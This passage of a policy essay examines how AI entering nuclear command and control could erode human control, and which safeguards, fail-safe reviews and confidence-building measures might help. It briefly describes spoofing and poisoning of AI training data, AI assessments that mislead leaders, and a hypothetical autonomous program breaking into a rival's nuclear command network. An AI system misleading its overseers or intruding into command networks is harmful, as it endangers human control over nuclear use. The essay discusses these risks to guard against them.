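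Russia's preference for talks among nuclear-armed states is not unreasonable either, because such talks have produced joint statements before. In January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". But Russia did not need the General Assembly or agreement among all five to make a promise about AI. China made its promise in a meeting with a single rival, and Russia has not done the same.

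## What rules and designs would put human control of nuclear weapons into practice?

A state could automate every step of a nuclear warning and still keep a human in the loop. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin imagines a system in which AI processes the satellite and radar data and gives the national leader a recommendation that it rates as very likely to be right. The leader makes the final decision, so on a narrow reading the state has kept its promise of human control. But the leader knows only what the AI has reported about the attack, and has only minutes to think of a reason to doubt it.

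Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, argued in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) that AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" could matter more than AI with direct authority over weapons. He warned of "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious than automation bias. An officer can guard against automation bias by checking a machine's output against other evidence, but this helps much less if AI has also selected and summarised that evidence.

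### What human control could mean

Governments and experts use "human control" for at least four different requirements.

| Meaning | What it requires | What it forbids | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final approval | A person decides whether to use nuclear weapons | Automatic launch | AI that assesses a warning alone and recommends a strike |
| Control of critical steps | People take part in every action that is critical to informing or executing the decision | Automatic launch; probably a warning assessment with no human involvement | An officer who merely passes on the AI's assessment |
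| Oversight of the whole system | People supervise all of NC3 | Any part of NC3 that runs unsupervised | AI in any part, if people can intervene |
| Meaningful control | The person deciding has the time, evidence and authority to reject the machine's advice | Advice that nobody can check in time | AI whose output people can check |

China and the United States have promised that humans will give final approval for the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France have pledged human control of critical steps, and the General Assembly asked for human oversight of the whole nuclear command system. Russia wrote in its national report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", according to Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.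 This describes Russian practice so generally that it would fit almost any row of the table.

The automated chain Lin describes would satisfy a promise that a human will give final approval. Only a requirement of meaningful human control would clearly rule it out even if an officer relayed the AI's assessment. Lin concedes that "meaningful" has no firm definition, but thinks the word at least draws attention to what the human is supposed to do.

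A government could make the term more precise by testing it. In an exercise, the warning system would falsely report an attack, and observers would record how often officers rejected the report in time. If they almost never did, their control would not be meaningful, regardless of the rules. The government could also specify what AI may do in each part of nuclear command. American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions, which *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists as managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing forces. A rule that let AI assist with monitoring but excluded it from directing forces would be much clearer than a promise about "critical" actions.

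### Safeguards and what they cost

**Keeping AI out of launch orders.** AI would play no part in checking the president's identity, in the coded message or in the crews' check of that message. Shanahan warns that enforcing limits on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, will be far harder than directing them towards a task. Leaving AI systems unconnected to the launch network would therefore be safer than instructing them not to use it. The main drawback is that AI could not redirect orders around damaged links. A state could regain some of this ability by letting AI route messages that it could neither read nor alter, with a backup that doesn't use AI in case the AI delayed or blocked a message.

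This exclusion would still allow other uses of AI. In the Heritage Foundation commentary *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants people to make launch decisions and the Pentagon to use language models to study how wars escalate.

**Independent confirmation.** A government could require two kinds of sensor, each with its own software, to confirm an attack. With the invented error rates used earlier, if the two systems fail independently, about 99 percent of the alarms that both raise are real, even on an ordinary day. But if 1 in 100 of each system's false alarms comes from a fault they share, only about half of these joint alarms are real. Using the same AI model in both systems could easily introduce such a fault.

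One simple check could be to compare AI output with fixed rules or physics models. Participants in an international project on civil nuclear power suggested this, according to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*. In missile warning, an ordinary program could check whether a missile could physically follow a reported track, although it would not catch a realistic simulation.

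Separate software needs separate teams and budgets. It also makes a missed attack more likely, because two systems that each detect 99 percent of attacks would both detect only about 98 percent. A state with submarines at sea can accept this risk more easily than one that depends on missiles in silos.

**Showing the evidence and the uncertainty.** Lin argues that an AI system combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the American false alarm of November 1979 for an attack, because a realistic training tape contains everything the sensors would report during a real one. An AI system with its own links to the radar and satellite sites might have found the error, as the officers did, but only because it could check evidence that didn't come from the computer that raised the alarm.

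Warning officers need radar tracks, but a president cannot study them in six minutes and needs a short statement of which sensors detected the attack, which did not, and which conclusions came from AI. Shanahan recommends that American leaders require assessments supporting nuclear options to disclose any use of generative AI, which writes text or creates images. Otherwise leaders may not know that AI has shaped an intelligence report written outside the nuclear system. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, uses a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people in February 2026, to illustrate the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence.

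Disclosure would require intelligence agencies to track AI use through several layers of summaries. Explaining the uncertainty would also take some of the president's time and might make a president hesitate during a real attack.

Separating nuclear networks from conventional ones can keep a failure in one from spreading to the other. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, warned in the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that if the Pentagon connects its nuclear and conventional networks as planned, an error in configuring conventional software could lead to accidental nuclear use. Engineers could limit the links between the networks to short messages in a fixed format, such as a time, a place and a type of object. This would make it hard for an intruder to send commands, but it would not stop false messages in the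 correct format.

Isolation would deny commanders some of the benefits they want from AI. In October 2024, the head of US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces, praised AI's potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". Crews would also have to practise working without the AI, or the isolated system would be of little use when the AI failed.

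**Testing against rare and deceptive inputs.** Hruby and Miller distinguish two kinds of attack on an AI system. In spoofing, an enemy designs an input to fool a finished model. In data poisoning, an enemy corrupts the model's training data, and the developers may not notice until the model makes a mistake. Testers could look for both weaknesses. For example, they could feed the model decoys and old exercise data, or secretly add corrupted examples to a copy of the training data to see whether the developers find them. Hruby and Miller call for checks to continue after the system enters service.

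No test can cover everything. Shanahan considers exercises and simulations necessary but insufficient, because no existing model captures how the whole command system would behave in a real crisis. Thorough testing also delays updates, so nuclear software would lag behind commercial software. This is a minor drawback, because the command network has run on outdated technology before, using floppy disks until 2019.

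**More time to decide.** All of these safeguards would work better if leaders had more time to use them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes moving away from nuclear postures that depend on launching quickly. A government could keep its silo-based missiles but stop planning to launch them before an enemy's warheads landed. It could go further and change the missiles so that crews needed hours to prepare them for launch, or get rid of them. Lin points out that removing vulnerable missiles would reduce the danger from a false warning, but takes no position on whether the United States should do it.

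If the United States waited instead of launching on warning, it might lose most of its roughly 400 silo-based missiles, though its submarines could still retaliate. If it took missiles off alert, returning them to alert in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack. Keeping them on alert but dropping the plan to launch on warning would avoid this problem, but an enemy could not tell whether the plan had changed.

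In New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, former US official Christopher Ford suggests using AI to make better use of the short time a president has to decide. He argues that decision support might help the president weigh the military effects and civilian deaths of each option more carefully. Keeping AI away from the president would mean losing this possible benefit. But Ford accepts that the decisions might still be worse than those a president could make with many human advisers and hours or days to think, so his argument is at least as good a reason to give the president more time.

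### Fail-safe reviews

Nuclear planners were using the term "fail-safe" by 1958. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) quotes a US Air Force memorandum from that year on how to send bombers towards their targets without committing them to attack. The crews would turn back unless they received a specific order to continue, so a broken radio would prevent an attack rather than cause one.

A fail-safe review looks for weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* gives examples of the measures involved, such as coded locks and the two-person rule, under which nobody can launch a weapon alone. Each state can review its own weapons without a treaty or foreign inspectors.

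In September 2026, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews that also cover AI. Its author, Isabelle Williams, argues that AI undermines three assumptions of earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. Reviewers would have to trace where AI affects nuclear decisions, including through intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. They would also need expertise in both fields, which few people have because most AI developers do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI.

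Only the United States is known to have carried out comprehensive reviews. An independent commission completed the first between 1990 and 1992, and the Navy later added coded control devices to its Trident submarine missiles. Congress ordered another review in a law for 2022, partly to prevent nuclear use after a false warning of attack (NTI 2022). According to NTI's project page, the review was completed in 2024 and officials briefed Congress, but Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet been briefed. If a specialist could not tell, the public is unlikely to know whether the government acted on the findings.

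The proposal is still one of the most practical available, because a state would gain from finding its own weaknesses even if its rivals did nothing. But a gap of 30 years between reviews would be far too long for AI, so governments would need to repeat at least part of the review after each major software change. A government could also complete a review and not fix the weaknesses it found.

Two features in the November 2026 issue of Arms Control Today, the Arms Control Association's journal, address the gap between principle and practice. One, *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. This call for agreements complements NTI's proposal, because a state can review its own software alone but needs a rival's cooperation to settle what that rival means by human control. The other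 feature, "Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations", shares its title with the September event at which Shanahan spoke.

### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. Common Dreams' *Almost Everything Dr. Strangelove Was True* (2014) calls this "always/never" dilemma a long-standing problem of nuclear command. A lock that stops a thief from using a weapon could also stop an authorised crew if it jammed or the code didn't arrive.

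In the 1950s the United States leaned towards "always". President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in case they had no time to call Washington, according to Nuclear Secrecy Blog. President Kennedy wanted tighter control. After a congressional committee reported on the weapons in Europe, he halted their spread among NATO allies, and engineers hurried to develop coded locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they cared more about readiness. The locks were first called "prescribed action links", then renamed "permissive action links" in the hope that a less restrictive name would appease the military.

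Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the 1970s, said the Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's long-range missiles and bombers, got around the locks on its Minuteman missiles by setting every code to zeros. In his detailed first-hand account, which *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* reproduces, the launch checklist required crews to make sure that nobody had dialled in any other digit. The command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about the locks interfering with a wartime order. The Air Force denies Blair's claim, according to The Diplomat's *Dr. Strangelove and the Insane Reality of Nuclear Command and Control* (2018).

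AI safeguards could meet the same resistance, because several would slow a response or deny commanders information. The current head of Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission of analysing large amounts of data, according to the Arms Control Association. Commanders who rely on such software may see a second check or an isolated network as a threat to readiness.

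Officers may also resist a ban on AI in the launch network less than they resisted the locks. They distrusted the locks partly because a new device might fail at the worst moment, and AI might too. Officers who worry about whether weapons will always work when ordered may therefore be glad to keep AI out.

The history of the locks partly supports Allen and Chan's idea of safety features that also improve performance. In Europe, a locked weapon was less dangerous if an enemy captured it, so the United States could spread its weapons more widely and make them harder to destroy. The lock therefore helped the military do something it wanted, despite what the Joint Chiefs had argued. Locks gave the Strategic Air Command no such benefit for its Minuteman missiles, which already sat in guarded silos on American soil, and Blair says the codes for those missiles were all zeros.

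The same pattern probably applies to AI. Commanders have their own reasons to want software that resists spoofing, recognises a faulty sensor and keeps working after a cyberattack. They have less to gain from a second confirmation that takes another minute, or from telling the president how uncertain a warning is. Political leaders would have to impose safeguards like these and send an independent inspector to check them. The inspector should look at checklists and exercises as well as designs, because a working lock would pass a technical inspection even if everyone knew the code. An officer who routinely approves whatever the AI recommends would similarly defeat a safeguard.

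Locks also cannot stop a president who has been deceived into ordering a launch. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and Machine Learning as Risk Factors*, restate the always/never problem as a computer security policy, under which authorised people must always be able to detect a threat and respond, and unauthorised people must never be able to launch. A president who ordered a launch because of a false AI assessment would be authorised, so the policy also needs to say that the system should not mislead the people entitled to use it.

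### Steps that need no inspectors

Rivals could adopt confidence-building measures without formal inspection. These are voluntary arrangements that reduce secrecy and help governments communicate. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) recommends judging recent American and Chinese agreements on AI as confidence-building measures, because they have no means of verification or enforcement and do not limit what either country can build.

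The easiest step is to publish doctrine. A government could state which nuclear functions exclude AI, which allow it to assist, and who must check its output. France's Defence Code shows that a state can publish rules on nuclear control without giving away secrets. It describes who is responsible for controlling the country's nuclear weapons and how France separates the people who safeguard them from those who would carry out an order. Britain has no single equivalent document, according to Berghofer. A published rule could misrepresent what a government actually does, but it would give legislators and officers at home a standard to apply, and other states could take a visible departure from it as a warning that something had changed.

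Shared definitions would prevent two governments from using the same words for different systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed that China and the United States define "meaningful human control" together, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Each could begin by saying whether software alone may declare a warning real, or whether a person must approve every cyberattack on the other's nuclear command. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that only people should have authority to start an AI-enabled attack of that kind. Cases like these might be easier to agree on than a general definition, and the two governments would at least discover any disagreement before a crisis.

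Countries could discuss testing methods without revealing weaknesses in their own systems. Hruby and Miller recommend that the United States openly publish research on fail-safe protocols for AI where this would not harm its security, and consider working on them with other countries. In 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, set a precedent by describing the locks on nuclear weapons in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. Two rivals could discuss how to detect poisoned data or show that two warning systems fail independently, while keeping their own software and test results secret. They would have to choose the topics carefully, because a method for finding weaknesses can also help an attacker.

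States could also agree to notify each other of AI incidents, and could start with the new channel between Washington and Beijing. The Cold War offers useful models. A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union aimed to reduce the risk of crises at sea, and in 1987 they agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber crises. But such arrangements are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

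An incident channel also has a particular weakness for AI, because a government that had ordered an autonomous program to break into a rival's nuclear command network would have every reason to call and say that nobody had ordered the attack. A denial would be more believable if the government had reported smaller failures before, had already published a rule against such attacks, and could immediately help the rival shut the program down.
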